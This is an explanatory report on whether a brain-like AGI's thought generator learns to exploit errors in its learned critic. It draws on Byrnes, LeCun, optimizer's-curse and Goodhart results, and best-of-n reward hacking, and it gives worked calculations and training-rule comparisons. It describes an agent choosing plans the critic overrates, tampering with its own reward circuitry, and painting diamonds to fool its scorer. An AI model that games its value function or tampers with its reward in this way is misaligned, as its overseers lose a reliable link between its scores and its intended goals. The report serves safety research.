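# Whether a brain-like AGI's thought generator will exploit errors in its learned value function

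## The parts of a brain-like agent and how they train one another

A brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match the full range of human abilities by running learning algorithms similar to those in the brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written a long account of how such a system might work. He studies these systems to help prevent the harm they could cause.

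In his account, one learned part of the agent produces thoughts and plans, and another learned part scores them. A smaller body of hard-coded circuitry issues reward, which the scoring part learns to predict. The scores then govern which plans the agent carries out. Because the scoring part learns from limited experience, some of its scores will be much too high. The part that produces thoughts is reinforced for high scores, so it might drift toward thoughts whose scores are mistaken. Researchers disagree about whether this would happen. This report covers that question and which design choices might prevent the drift.

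In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes describes the brain's algorithm as a variant of model-based reinforcement learning that no one has yet invented. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward whatever brought more of it. "Model-based" means that the program also learns a model of the world and uses it to predict consequences before acting. Many such programs have an actor, which picks what to do, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. Byrnes's "thought generator" is roughly the actor and the world-model together. His critic is one of many predictors he calls "thought assessors". He calls the hard-coded part the "steering subsystem".

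### One thought, from proposal to correction

A woman is at her desk at seven in the evening and has not eaten since noon. A thought comes to her: *I'll walk down to the noodle shop.*

Her thought generator, which Byrnes places roughly in the cortex, produced it. By "thought" he means everything the cortex is doing at that moment, including what she sees, remembers, intends and expects. Her world-model rules out many thoughts. For example, she can imagine sitting at the counter, but she cannot believe she is there while looking at her own desk. Past reinforcement has made some of the remaining thoughts more likely than others. "Noodle shop" and "leftovers in the fridge" are different patterns of activity in overlapping pools of neurons, so on Byrnes's account the brain cannot hold both at once. It compares them in sequence, and the better one returns and stays.

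The thought assessors now score the noodle-shop thought. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, and each learns to predict a single signal. One predicts salivation, and another predicts the release of the stress hormone cortisol. The designers of an AGI could choose other signals, such as honesty. The critic predicts valence, Byrnes's word for the brain's overall signal of how good or bad a thought is. All of the assessors take their input from activity inside the generator, so they can respond to an idea before she has moved or smelled anything.

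Byrnes calls the resulting list of numbers a scorecard, and it lets innate circuits respond to learned concepts. Her concept of this particular shop sits somewhere in an enormous unlabelled network that she built up over her lifetime. Genes can't specify a connection to that concept, but they can specify a circuit that responds to a line meaning "about to eat". Learning then determines which of her concepts should activate that line.

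The steering subsystem (in people, the hypothalamus and brainstem) combines the scorecard with signals about pain, hunger and so on, and outputs the final valence. On a question like this one, it often has no independent evidence and passes the critic's number through. It can also override the critic. If she were nauseous, the entry for "about to eat" would coincide with a nausea signal, and the valence could turn negative even though the critic's number had not changed. Here the valence is positive, so the thought persists, starts to drive her muscles, and leads to thoughts about her coat and keys. If the valence had been strongly negative, the thought would have vanished and the generator would have produced a different one.

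Byrnes suggests that she gets up, rather than sitting and thinking pleasantly about noodles, because the critic learns very early in life how closely different kinds of thought precede getting what they are about. Daydreams sometimes lead to plans, which more often lead to meals. So a daydream about noodles scores a little above zero, a workable plan to get some scores higher, and a hand on the door handle scores higher still. Each step toward the shop brings a small rise in valence, and the new thought displaces the old one. Byrnes concedes that he has no rigorous model of this stage, and it is the part of the account that relies most on intuition.

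When she eats, the taste signals split into two branches. One goes to the cortex, which uses it to model the world. The other goes to the brainstem, where innate circuits react to salt, warmth, and food arriving in an empty stomach. The steering subsystem uses that reaction to produce what Byrnes calls ground truth in hindsight, and sends this signal back to the assessors. Each assessor then adjusts its internal connections so that its prediction would have been closer to that signal.

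To a first approximation, whatever thought is active when the signal arrives gets the credit, which is a crude rule. If she runs into an old friend at the counter, some of the pleasure of that meeting will be credited to the shop, and next week the idea of going there will score higher than the food alone would justify.

She cannot correct this or make it worse at will. She can choose what to think about, but her assessors learn only from the signals that the steering subsystem sends them. Byrnes regards this separation as essential to the design. If the rule that trains the generator could also alter the critic, learning would quickly push every score to its maximum, and the agent would stop doing anything useful. The separation prevents this, but the generator can still get high scores indirectly, by producing thoughts that the unaltered critic scores too highly.

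The generator also learns, in two ways. It improves its world-model by predicting its next sensory inputs and correcting the model when the actual inputs differ. It also learns to produce thoughts that score well on valence, the number the critic assigns. That number therefore affects both whether the current thought survives and which thoughts come up later. The generator also influences the critic, because the critic is trained only on thoughts the generator produces.

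### The correction in numbers

The standard way to train a critic is temporal-difference learning, and Byrnes's scheme is a close relative of it. At each step the learner computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the agent's current situation, which for Byrnes includes its current thought, and s′ is its situation one step later. V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's scores for those situations, and r is the reward that arrives between them. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant reward count for less than immediate reward. If the error δ is positive, things are going better than the critic predicted, and learning raises V(s) by some fraction α of δ. If δ is negative, V(s) falls.

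Take the woman on her way to the shop. The critic scores "walking to the noodle shop" at 4 and "bowl on the table" at 6. Set γ to 0.9 and α to 0.5. When the bowl arrives she has not tasted anything, so r is 0, and

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4

The score for walking to the shop rises by half of that, to 4.7. The agent has not yet received any food, so the critic has only moved an earlier estimate closer to its own later estimate. If the later estimate is wrong, the update has copied part of its error into the earlier one.

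Now she eats, and the noodles are poor. Say the reward is 2 and the episode ends there, so V(s′) is 0. The error is 2 − 6 = −4, and the score for a bowl on the table drops from 6 to 4. The score for walking to the shop stays at 4.7 until her next visit, when the bowl arrives and an error of 0.9 × 4 − 4.7 = −1.1 starts to lower it.

Textbook versions of the method are slow because a correction moves back one step per attempt. With steps of a third of a second, a person would need roughly ten million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes replies that the critic's inputs include concepts that stay active for a long time. "Getting noodles" is active in her head on the stairs, in the street and at the table, so one bad bowl can lower the score of all three at once. This answers the speed problem well, but it also means that a mistaken score attached to a concept affects every thought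 containing that concept, including thoughts she has never had before.

His version differs from the textbook in a few other ways. A textbook critic estimates the discounted sum of all future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain's critic comes closer to predicting the next output that the steering subsystem bases on its own evidence, whenever that comes. For example, he says we don't remember a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds as twice as bad as one that hurts for twenty. He holds this view tentatively and doubts that it matters much. He also expects the brain to skip some updates. If the woman gets a phone call with bad news as she walks, the sudden drop in valence is not evidence about noodles, so a sensible learner would briefly set α to zero.

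### LeCun's version

Byrnes started from the brain, but Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, arrived at a similar layout by asking how to build machines that learn as efficiently as animals. He described it in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which he presents as a position paper about where research should go. The paper does not report a finished system.

LeCun's equivalent of Byrnes's reward and critic is a cost module that outputs a single number for the agent's discomfort. In Meta AI's summary of the proposal, the module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so training can't change it. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the violation of a built-in behavioural rule. The critic is trainable and predicts the future intrinsic cost. LeCun's design also includes a perception module, a world model, an actor, and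 a "configurator" that sets up the other modules for the task at hand. In slides for a physics colloquium, LeCun (2022) adds a short-term memory that stores episodes of states together with their costs, which a critic can learn from.

The agent plans by search. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow (Rose-Hulman, 2024, course slides on the design). For the trip to the noodle shop, the sequence might be to put on a coat, take the stairs, turn left at the corner, and order. The cost module then assigns a cost to the predicted result. Every step is differentiable, meaning that the agent can calculate how a small change to any one action would raise or lower the final cost. It can therefore adjust the whole sequence to lower the cost, repeat, and act once the predicted cost is low enough.

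LeCun's agent and Byrnes's differ in how they search. LeCun's minimises a cost and Byrnes's maximises valence, but that is only a difference of sign. Byrnes's generator produces a thought, receives an evaluation of it, and either keeps the thought or produces another. It has learned habits about what to produce, but it does not calculate which change to the current thought would most improve the evaluation. LeCun's actor does calculate this, so wherever the critic underestimates a cost, the gradient can lead the actor straight to that error.

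The designs also differ in what the hard-wired part can evaluate. LeCun's memory stores intrinsic costs for predicted states as well as present ones, so the fixed rules can evaluate an imagined future directly. Byrnes's steering subsystem has access to the imagined future only through a scorecard filled in by learned predictors. But it receives many separate predictions about a thought, whereas LeCun's agent reduces everything to one number. A plan that Byrnes's critic rated too highly might still look odd on another line of the scorecard.

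### How much of the neuroscience is settled

Byrnes's account depends on a claim about the brain that other scientists dispute. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* he proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain starts life without useful content and acquires all of it by learning. Both a neural network with random initial weights and a memory that begins empty learn from scratch in this sense. *Two subsystems*, the next part of the series, lists the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum among the regions that learn this way. The claim allows for innate structure. For example, an image-recognition network can have a built-in tendency to look for local patterns but no useful content about images until it is trained.

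Byrnes has drawn up a list, which he calls a caricature, of who supports and who opposes the idea of learning from scratch. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorists Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George as likely supporters. He counts most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, among the opponents, along with Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model the mind as a kind of probabilistic program. The evolutionary psychologists hold that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. Supporters of learning from scratch cite cases where cortex takes on a new job, as when the visual areas of blind people come to process echoes. Opponents can answer that specialised regions appear in much the same places in different people. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* sides with Byrnes and praises his synthesis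 of the literature, but its author is not a neutral judge, having argued since 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain.

The dispute matters less for building a machine, because engineers can start a critic from random weights whatever the cortex does. It matters more when someone uses human behavior to predict a machine's. If human critics behave tolerably well because evolution built good content into them, a critic that starts from random weights will not have that benefit.

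### Blind spots, and two faults that resemble them

Call a set of thoughts a blind spot if the critic scores them much higher than the designers' intended standard would. Write V(t) for the critic's score of a thought t, R(t) for the reward that acting on it would really bring, and U(t) for its worth by the intended standard. Then

V(t) − U(t) = (V(t) − R(t)) + (R(t) − U(t))

The first bracket on the right is the critic's error in predicting reward, and the second is the designers' error in specifying it. The concern here is the first, so assume for now that the designers got the reward right and the second bracket is zero. The noodle shop after the chance meeting is then a small blind spot. The critic scores it at 9, but the meal would bring a reward of 3, which is also what it is worth.

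If the second bracket is the large one, the reward is wrong. Human taste circuits respond strongly to sugar and fat. The woman's critic may score a dessert at 8, and the dessert may bring a reward of 8, while a doctor might put its worth at 2. Her critic predicted the reward correctly, so eating more dessert will not bring its score closer to the doctor's. Byrnes worries a great deal about this fault. He writes that an AGI's source code will have a slot for the reward function, and that the wrong code in that slot would produce an agent indifferent to whether people live or die.

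Tampering can occur even when the critic predicts correctly. If a drug made her brainstem respond to plain boiled rice as if it were a feast, a critic that gave a high score to "take the drug, then eat rice" would be accurate, because the signal would arrive. But the plan damages the link between the signal and the food. Byrnes gives the example of a person who thinks of having surgery on their own steering subsystem. The hard-coded circuitry has no model of what the surgery would do. It receives a scorecard as it would for any other plan, and if the scores are good, the valence is positive and the plan goes ahead.

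The faults can overlap. A critic might badly overrate a tampering plan that would bring little reward, and the plan would then also be in a blind spot. Which fault it counts as depends on where the high score comes from.

A blind spot does no harm until a thought inside it wins. An exploit is a thought or plan that wins selection because it falls in a blind spot. The word implies nothing about motive, since the woman who sets off for the mediocre noodle shop thinks it is a good place to eat. An overrated thought that wins is not an exploit if it would also have won with an accurate score. If the noodle shop would have beaten the leftovers anyway, the error did not change her choice.

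## Why picking the highest-scored thought favours the critic's errors

Suppose the woman is choosing between three dinners that she would enjoy equally. Her critic's score for each is off by a random amount, too high as often as too low, and she picks the one with the highest score. Her choice therefore depends only on the errors. The score of the dinner she picks will be too high unless all three scores are too low, which happens one time in eight. So on average her dinner will disappoint her, even though the critic doesn't generally overrate dinners.

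Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment with three equally good options is 0.85. It shrinks as the options' true values move apart. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler put it at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. With the wider gap, the chooser picks the best option 98 per cent of the time because the errors are rarely large enough to change the order.

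The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is that the estimate is too optimistic, but the decision may still be good. The woman's dinner disappoints her, but neither of the others would have been better. So it isn't enough to show that a winning thought's score is too high; we also have to show that the errors make the agent's choices worse.

### How the overestimate gets into the critic

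Reinforcement learning researchers had met the same effect earlier. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied Q-learning, a method that learns a score for each action in each situation. Its update resembles the temporal-difference rule, except that V(s′) becomes the highest score among the actions available at s′. Say that n actions are equally good, and that each score has an independent error somewhere between −ε and ε, with every size equally likely. Taking the maximum then makes the target too high by an average of

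γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five dinners worth 4 each and errors of up to 1 either way, the best-looking dinner scores 4.67 on average. With γ at 0.9, the target for the step before dinner is therefore 0.6 too high. That step's inflated score then raises the target for the step before it, and so on back. In a simulated robot task where the largest possible reward was 1, Thrun and Schwartz often saw one type of network learn values too high by 10 or more. They calculated that on a route of 60 steps with five actions at each, errors of more than about 0.0094 could stop the method from learning the best route. *ADDQ* (2025) describes overestimation as harmful to the critics in modern actor-critic systems too.

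Byrnes's scheme doesn't explicitly take a maximum, but the agent keeps the thoughts that score well, so the later score in each update tends to belong to a thought that was kept for its high score. Thrun and Schwartz suggest relying more on rewards the agent has received and less on later estimates. If Byrnes is right that the brain's critic mostly predicts the steering subsystem's next independent output, the brain already does some of this.

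### More search can still find better plans

The critic's score for a plan is V = U + X, where U is the plan's true value and X is the critic's error. Suppose U and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The generator produces n plans, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score.

The scores then have a variance of 2, half from true worth and half from error. So a plan is worth half its score on average, and one that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. With n = 10 the winner scores about 2.18 on average and is worth 1.09. With n = 100 it scores 3.55 and is worth 1.77, and with n = 10,000 it scores 5.44 and is worth 2.72.

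The chosen plans kept improving as the overestimate grew from 1.09 to 2.72, so the growing gap between scores and outcomes is less alarming than it looks on its own. A plan picked at random would be worth 0, and a perfect critic choosing among 10,000 plans would find one worth about 3.85, so this very noisy critic still gets about 71 per cent of the possible gain. An agent like this should search as much as its resources allow, and should expect the plan it picks to turn out worse than its score.

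### One exploit is enough

Now suppose that a small fraction p of the generator's proposals are exploits, and that every exploit outscores every sound plan. A single exploit among the n proposals will then win. Each proposal is sound with probability 1 − p, and all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the agent picks an exploit is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000, this comes to 1 per cent at n = 100 and 63 per cent at n = 10,000. The table combines this with the noisy critic from the previous example. It assumes that carrying out an exploit is harmful, with a true worth of −10.

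| Plans considered | Mean worth of the winner, no exploits | Chance of picking an exploit | Mean worth of the winner, with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63% | −5.3 |

The last column rises and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern reward hacking and lists three others: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

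Testing on a smaller search would probably not reveal the problem. If the agent considers 1,000 plans and engineers inspect every one, they have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no exploit. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and a learned scorer picks one. An error confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the average outcome by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the full range of possible worth. This limit is close to zero until n approaches 1/δ. They conclude that no finite pool of answers can certify a search larger than the pool. A critic's average accuracy is also a poor guide, because with 64 answers the winner comes from the top 1 per cent of scores about half the time.

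### The tail of the error distribution

The two examples differ in how quickly large errors become rare. Statisticians call the far end of a distribution its tail. A light tail, like the normal distribution's, thins out very fast. A heavy tail thins out more slowly than any exponential curve, so extreme values are much more common.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can decide the outcome. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) They imagine accepting a random option from among those that score above some bar t, and then raising the bar. Assume that the error X is independent of the true worth U. If X has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than the usual one) and U's tail is sufficiently lighter, then

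mean of U given U + X ≥ t → mean of U, as t → ∞

Extreme selection then does no better than picking at random. If X instead has a tail lighter than any exponential, and there is no limit to how good an option can be, the mean worth of the accepted options grows without bound as selection gets stricter.

Suppose one plan is worth 0 and another is worth 1. To score above 10, the first needs an error above 10 and the second needs an error above 9. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error above 9 is nearly 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so a high score is very strong evidence that a plan is good. If the chance of an error above x instead falls off as 1/x³, an error above 9 is only 1.37 times as likely. For scores above 100, the ratio falls to 1.03, so the score is almost no evidence of which plan is better.

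Gui and colleagues derive the corresponding result for best-of-n when true worth has a ceiling. With normal errors, the winner keeps getting better as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tail is exactly exponential, it improves and then levels off, because once a score is above the ceiling on true worth, a still higher score is no better evidence that the plan is good. With heavy-tailed errors, the winner's worth eventually falls back to the average. In simulated searches of up to 512 options, the winner's worth peaked and then declined under the four heaviest-tailed error distributions they tried, and a closer correlation between score and worth only delayed the decline. With one distribution that had a much thinner tail, the winner was still improving at 512 options, although the same theorem implies that it must eventually decline too.

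All of this assumes that the size of the critic's error doesn't depend on the plan's worth, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. They give an example where light tails don't help. True worth is standard normal. Plans worth between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a variance of 4, and the critic scores all other plans perfectly. The critic is unbiased at every level of worth, but almost every extreme score belongs to a plan in the middle band. Raising the score threshold therefore never lifts the average worth of the plans that pass much above 1. Gui and colleagues show that if normal errors are largest for the worst options, a large enough search does worse than choosing at random.

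Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a rough formula for where the trouble starts. Let correct answers have scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w, all normal. If wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at around

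n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

With means 3 apart and standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, n* is about 90. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5 instead, n* is about 66 million. So a fairly small change in how erratically a critic scores bad plans can determine whether an agent fails within seconds or practically never.

The evidence on real learned scorers is mixed. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models (networks that score a language model's text) and found score distributions that mostly looked light-tailed. Yano and colleagues had six reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers often varied more, which is the dangerous pattern. Gui and colleagues looked at 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per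 question. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. These results suggest that dependence between error and worth is a more likely source of trouble than heavy tails as such. They also suggest that small searches are usually safe, but by the argument above, that is little evidence about large ones.

### Marking down high scores

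Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The agent treats a score as evidence and combines it with a prior, meaning its expectation of how good plans usually are. If true worth has mean 0 and variance 1, and the score for a given plan has a normal error with variance σ², the corrected estimate is

V / (1 + σ²)

In the first worked example σ is 1, so the agent should halve every score. Halving removes the disappointment, but the same plan still wins. The correction can change the choice only if the agent trusts some scores less than others. Suppose a familiar plan scores 3 with σ = 0.5, and a strange one scores 6 with σ = 3. The corrected values are 2.4 and 0.6, so the familiar plan wins.

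The standard reply is that the agent also has to learn σ and can get it wrong. If it believes that σ is 0.5 for the strange plan too, that plan's corrected value is 4.8 and it wins. A wide search for high corrected values will find plans whose estimated σ is too low as well as plans whose score is too high.

This reply is right, but the correction can still help, because an exploit now succeeds only if both the critic and the estimate of σ are wrong about it. If the correction caught 99 exploits in 100, p would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, and the agent could consider a hundred times as many plans at the same risk. That catch rate is doubtful, because the critic and the estimate of σ learn from the same limited experience and may well fail on the same plans.

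The agent can also use a prior to recognise scores that are too good to be true. In the worked example, a sound plan scores above 8 less than once in a hundred million. If 1 proposal in 10,000 is an exploit and all exploits score above 8, then practically every plan scoring above 8 is an exploit, and the agent should reject it. But sound plans score above 5 about twice in 10,000. If the exploits scored just above 5, they would make up about a third of the plans in that range, and rejecting them all would also discard the agent's best sound plans.

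### Proposal rate, amount of search, and the exploit's score

Whether the agent picks an exploit depends on how often the generator proposes exploits, how many proposals the agent compares, and how highly the critic scores exploits.

The severe example assumed that exploits beat everything, so it understates how much their score matters. If p stays at 1 in 10,000 but the critic scores every exploit at exactly 4, an exploit seldom turns up in a small search, and in a large one some sound plan will almost certainly score above 4 and beat it. The chance of picking an exploit peaks at about 1.5 per cent, at around 420 proposals, and then falls as the search grows. So a critic with many moderate errors can be less dangerous than one with a few enormous ones.

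If exploits do outscore everything else, the agent is more likely than not to pick one once n passes about 0.7/p, or 7,000 proposals in the example. A person having three thoughts a second would take around 40 minutes to produce that many, and many would be minor variations on each other, so the effective number would be lower. A machine could be far faster, unless its designers limit how hard it searches. The formula also assumes that the agent samples plans and compares them. An agent like LeCun's, which follows a gradient toward a better score, can reach plans that sampling would practically never produce. Kwa and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search against one reward model and found a text that scored 2.24, while a language model's ordinary output averaged 0.33. The language model's own chance of writing that text was about e^−1340.

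The proposal rate, p, has been fixed so far, but in a brain-like agent it would change because the generator learns from the critic's scores. If that learning raised p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the agent would reach the same 63 per cent chance of picking an exploit after 100 proposals.

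## What the generator learns from the critic

The generator will propose exploits only by accident if it learns nothing about how the critic scores thoughts. But learning a lot about the scores would also teach it something about the critic's mistakes, so the proposal rate p could climb. How much it learns depends on its training rule.

The generator produces thought t in situation s with probability π(t|s). The strengths of the generator's internal connections, θ, determine this probability, and training adjusts them. The gradient ∇ log π(t|s) is the direction in which to move θ to make t more likely.

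### Reward alone

The simplest rule is called policy gradient. The agent tries something, adds up the reward that follows, and adjusts the generator by

Δθ = η G ∇ log π(t|s)

where G is the total reward that arrived after t, and η is a small step size. In the words of Stanford CS 224R's *Actor Critic Methods*, a set of lecture slides, "good stuff is made more likely" and bad stuff less likely.

The critic doesn't appear in this rule, so the generator can't learn the critic's errors from it. The agent might still use a critic to choose among proposals. If the critic led it to choose an exploit, the reward would be low, and over time the generator would shift toward plans that produced more reward. This rule therefore tends to lower p.

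Its weakness is noise. Suppose the woman chooses between noodles, which bring a reward of 1, and leftovers, which bring 0. One adjustable number sets her probability of choosing noodles, which starts at one half. With η at 1, choosing noodles raises the number by 0.5, and choosing leftovers leaves it unchanged. The average change is 0.25, but no single dinner produces that change. In a longer task, G also includes the results of everything else the agent did, so the contribution of one thought is hard to isolate. *Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation & Theoretical Guarantees* (Vaswani, Kazemi and colleagues, 2023) gives this variance, and the extra experience it requires, as the reason for adding a critic.

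### One number per thought

Actor-critic methods replace G with the error that also trains the critic:

Δθ = η δ ∇ log π(t|s), with δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In this role, δ is an estimate of the "advantage", or how much better the thought turned out than the agent's usual choice in that situation.

The critic's scores enter δ twice, but only errors in the score after the choice affect what the generator learns on average. V(s) is the score before the choice, so it is the same whichever dinner she picks. In the example, V(s) should be 0.5. Choosing noodles then changes her preference for noodles by (1 − 0.5) × 0.5, and choosing leftovers changes it by (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5). Both equal 0.25, so the update has no noise. If the critic is badly wrong and V(s) is 10, the two changes become −4.5 and +5, which is very noisy, but the average is still 0.25.

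V(s′) is the critic's score for the situation after the choice, so it can differ between dinners. With γ = 1, if the critic gives 3 to the situation after she picks leftovers when it should give 0, the change for leftovers is (3 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = −1.25. The average change is then −0.5, so she learns to prefer the worse dinner. Clawdemy's *Summary*, a short set of course notes, likewise says that bias enters when the critic's later estimates stand in for reward.

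In Byrnes's account, the thought generator learns from a single number, valence. He treats the current thought as part of the situation, so V(s′) includes the critic's score for the thought itself. A high score can therefore reinforce a thought before the agent has acted on it.

To see how fast this could raise p, suppose that one adjustable number controls how often the generator proposes exploits, that p starts at 1 in 10,000, and that nothing corrects the critic. Let δ be 10 for every exploit and η be 0.1. Each exploit the generator proposes then multiplies p by about 2.7. The generator produces 10,000 thoughts on average before it reaches the first exploit, another 3,700 before the second, and another 1,350 before the third. It reaches the fifth after about 15,700 thoughts, which brings p to 1.5 per cent. At three thoughts a second, that takes about an hour and a half.

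The quick rise in p depends mostly on the assumption that one number controls all the exploits. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 unrelated exploits, and the generator proposes each one once in 10 million thoughts. Finding one exploit raises the rate for that one only, and total p goes up by less than 0.2 per cent. So p climbs quickly only if the exploits share something that the generator can learn to reproduce.

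### Slopes passed back through the critic

If a thought is a list of numbers and the critic is differentiable, training can use more than the score. It can use the critic's slopes, meaning how much the score would change if each number in the thought changed slightly. The rule is

Δθ = η (∂t/∂θ) · ∇V(t)

Here ∇V(t) is the list of slopes, and ∂t/∂θ converts them into changes in the generator's connections.

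A critic might score a diamond at 5 times its hardness plus 3 times its blueness, although the reward depends only on hardness. The generator proposes getting a diamond with hardness 1 and blueness 0.1, which the critic scores at 5.3, compared with 5 for the usual diamond. Under the one-number rule, the generator receives a signal of 0.3 but no information about which feature produced it. Under the slope rule, it receives a 5 for hardness and a 3 for blueness, and immediately starts shifting toward bluer diamonds. If thoughts had 1,000 features, the generator would need at least 1,000 scored thoughts to work out the slopes under the one-number rule, but only one thought under the slope rule.

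Slopes also carry information about thoughts just beyond the ones the agent has had. A generator that has never proposed a very blue diamond still gets a push toward one, and the pushes continue as long as the score keeps rising. But slopes only reflect nearby thoughts. Some bizarre combination of concepts might score 50, but if everything between it and the agent's usual thoughts scores badly, the slopes lead away from it.

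Byrnes's scheme doesn't pass slopes back. LeCun's agent follows them when it plans, and its designers could train the actor with them too.

### Search when the agent decides

An agent can also use the critic only when it makes a decision, by choosing the highest-scored of n proposals. This requires no update to the generator, so it can find exploits even if the generator has learned nothing from the critic. The odds of finding one are then those given in the previous section, with p fixed.

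Search starts to change p if the designers train the generator to imitate the winners, as some game-playing programs do. Writing t* for the winning thought, the rule is

Δθ = η ∇ log π(t*|s)

Suppose exploits outscore everything else and the generator learns to copy the highest-scoring thought from each search exactly. Each round of training then raises p, the chance that a generated thought is an exploit, to 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of thoughts generated per search. With n = 100, p rises from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent in the first round and to 63 per cent in the second. A round would take many searches, because at the start only one search in a hundred finds an exploit.

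Designers could instead train the generator on examples of human behaviour and keep the critic's scores out of its training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) looks at proposals in which a helper system assists in aligning a main one, and rates the risk that the main system will exploit the helper. It rates this risk as low to medium for imitation learning and high for training on human feedback, where the reward usually comes from a learned model of people's ratings. The paper acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, but they fit the update rules, because an imitator is rewarded for matching its examples and gains nothing from a high score from the helper.

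### PolicyGradientBot and ActorCriticBot

Two commenters on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI alignment takes place, argued about these routes under the question *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* A part of a system is adversarially robust if it works even on inputs selected to make it fail. The person asking could see why ChatGPT needs this, since some users try to break it, but not what inside an AI system would attack the system's own safety properties.

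One commenter, the pessimist, said the agent's planning would exploit errors in the value function, because planning searches for whatever the function scores highly. The other, the optimist, thought an agent with a decent but imperfect value function would have no particular reason to look for the function's flaws. After several exchanges, it became clear that they were picturing different agents, and the pessimist began giving the agents names.

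They agreed that ThermodynamicBot would need a robust critic. This agent samples an entire imagined future h, including its own action, with probability proportional to exp(U(h)/T), where U is the agent's learned score for the future (elsewhere, U means the future's true worth) and T is a small number. Futures with absurdly high scores therefore dominate the sampling. The optimist doubted, however, that anyone could build a competent agent this way.

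The optimist preferred an agent that samples from a learned generator and then picks a good option. This is like drawing 10,000 samples from an image generator that produces natural-looking pictures and keeping the five that a flawed face detector scores highest. The optimist bet that all five would still be faces, even though the detector would give higher scores to certain patterns of noise. The pessimist agreed, provided that the search was too small to turn up a freak picture and that the generator was not trained on the detector's scores. If it were trained on them, the pessimist expected it to start producing pictures that fool the detector.

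PolicyGradientBot is a large network that takes in observations and outputs predictions and actions, and it learns from reward alone. The pessimist allowed that training it is close to training behaviour directly, though it could still go wrong. But the pessimist objected that policy gradient is too noisy, and too poor at assigning credit to individual actions, to produce an AGI. The optimist replied that variants of policy gradient already do some impressive things, and that the actions could include mental ones, such as running the world-model forward.

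The main disagreement was over ActorCriticBot. The pessimist argued that such agents learn quickly because the gradients from critic to actor carry a lot of information, including some about the critic's weaknesses. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, the gradients push the actor more strongly toward actions that obtain blue ones. In a new room with a bucket of blue paint, that agent might well paint its diamonds blue. It wouldn't have to inspect its critic first, because the actor would already have learned the bias.

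The optimist answered that an actor responds to features of the present situation that came before good results in the past, rather than consulting a copy of the critic. Suppose an agent earned money in training by doing tasks and never counterfeited any. Its critic might score counterfeiting very highly, but it never produced that score in training because the agent was never in that situation, so no update trained the actor to pursue counterfeiting.

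Part of this dispute arises because the name "actor-critic" covers different training methods. In the pessimist's ActorCriticBot, gradients run backwards from the critic into the actor, which is the slope rule. The optimist lists actor-critic methods as variants of policy gradient, most of which send the actor one number. The actor picks up a critic's bias toward blue much faster under the slope rule, so each commenter's intuition fits the agent that commenter had in mind.

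### When the agent would paint its diamonds

For the blue-paint story to work, the bias has to show up in training, and it can do so in two ways.

Blue diamonds might have brought more reward in training than clear ones, say 8 against 5. The critic's higher score for blue diamonds is then accurate, and no reward will correct it. Later the agent finds the paint, and the critic scores a painted diamond 8 although it brings a reward of 5. This is a plausible blind spot. But PolicyGradientBot would also have learned to pursue blue diamonds, because the extra reward was in G. So this version of the example gives no reason to prefer one training route over another.

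The critic might instead overrate blue diamonds that brought no extra reward. It could have credited blueness with reward from something else that happened at the same time, as the woman's critic credited the noodle shop with the pleasure of meeting a friend. PolicyGradientBot can make a similar mistake, because the coincidental reward is in G too. But each coincidence affects it only once, and later blue diamonds that bring no extra reward don't push it further toward blue. A generator trained on the critic's scores can be pushed further every time it thinks of a blue diamond, until reward corrects the critic.

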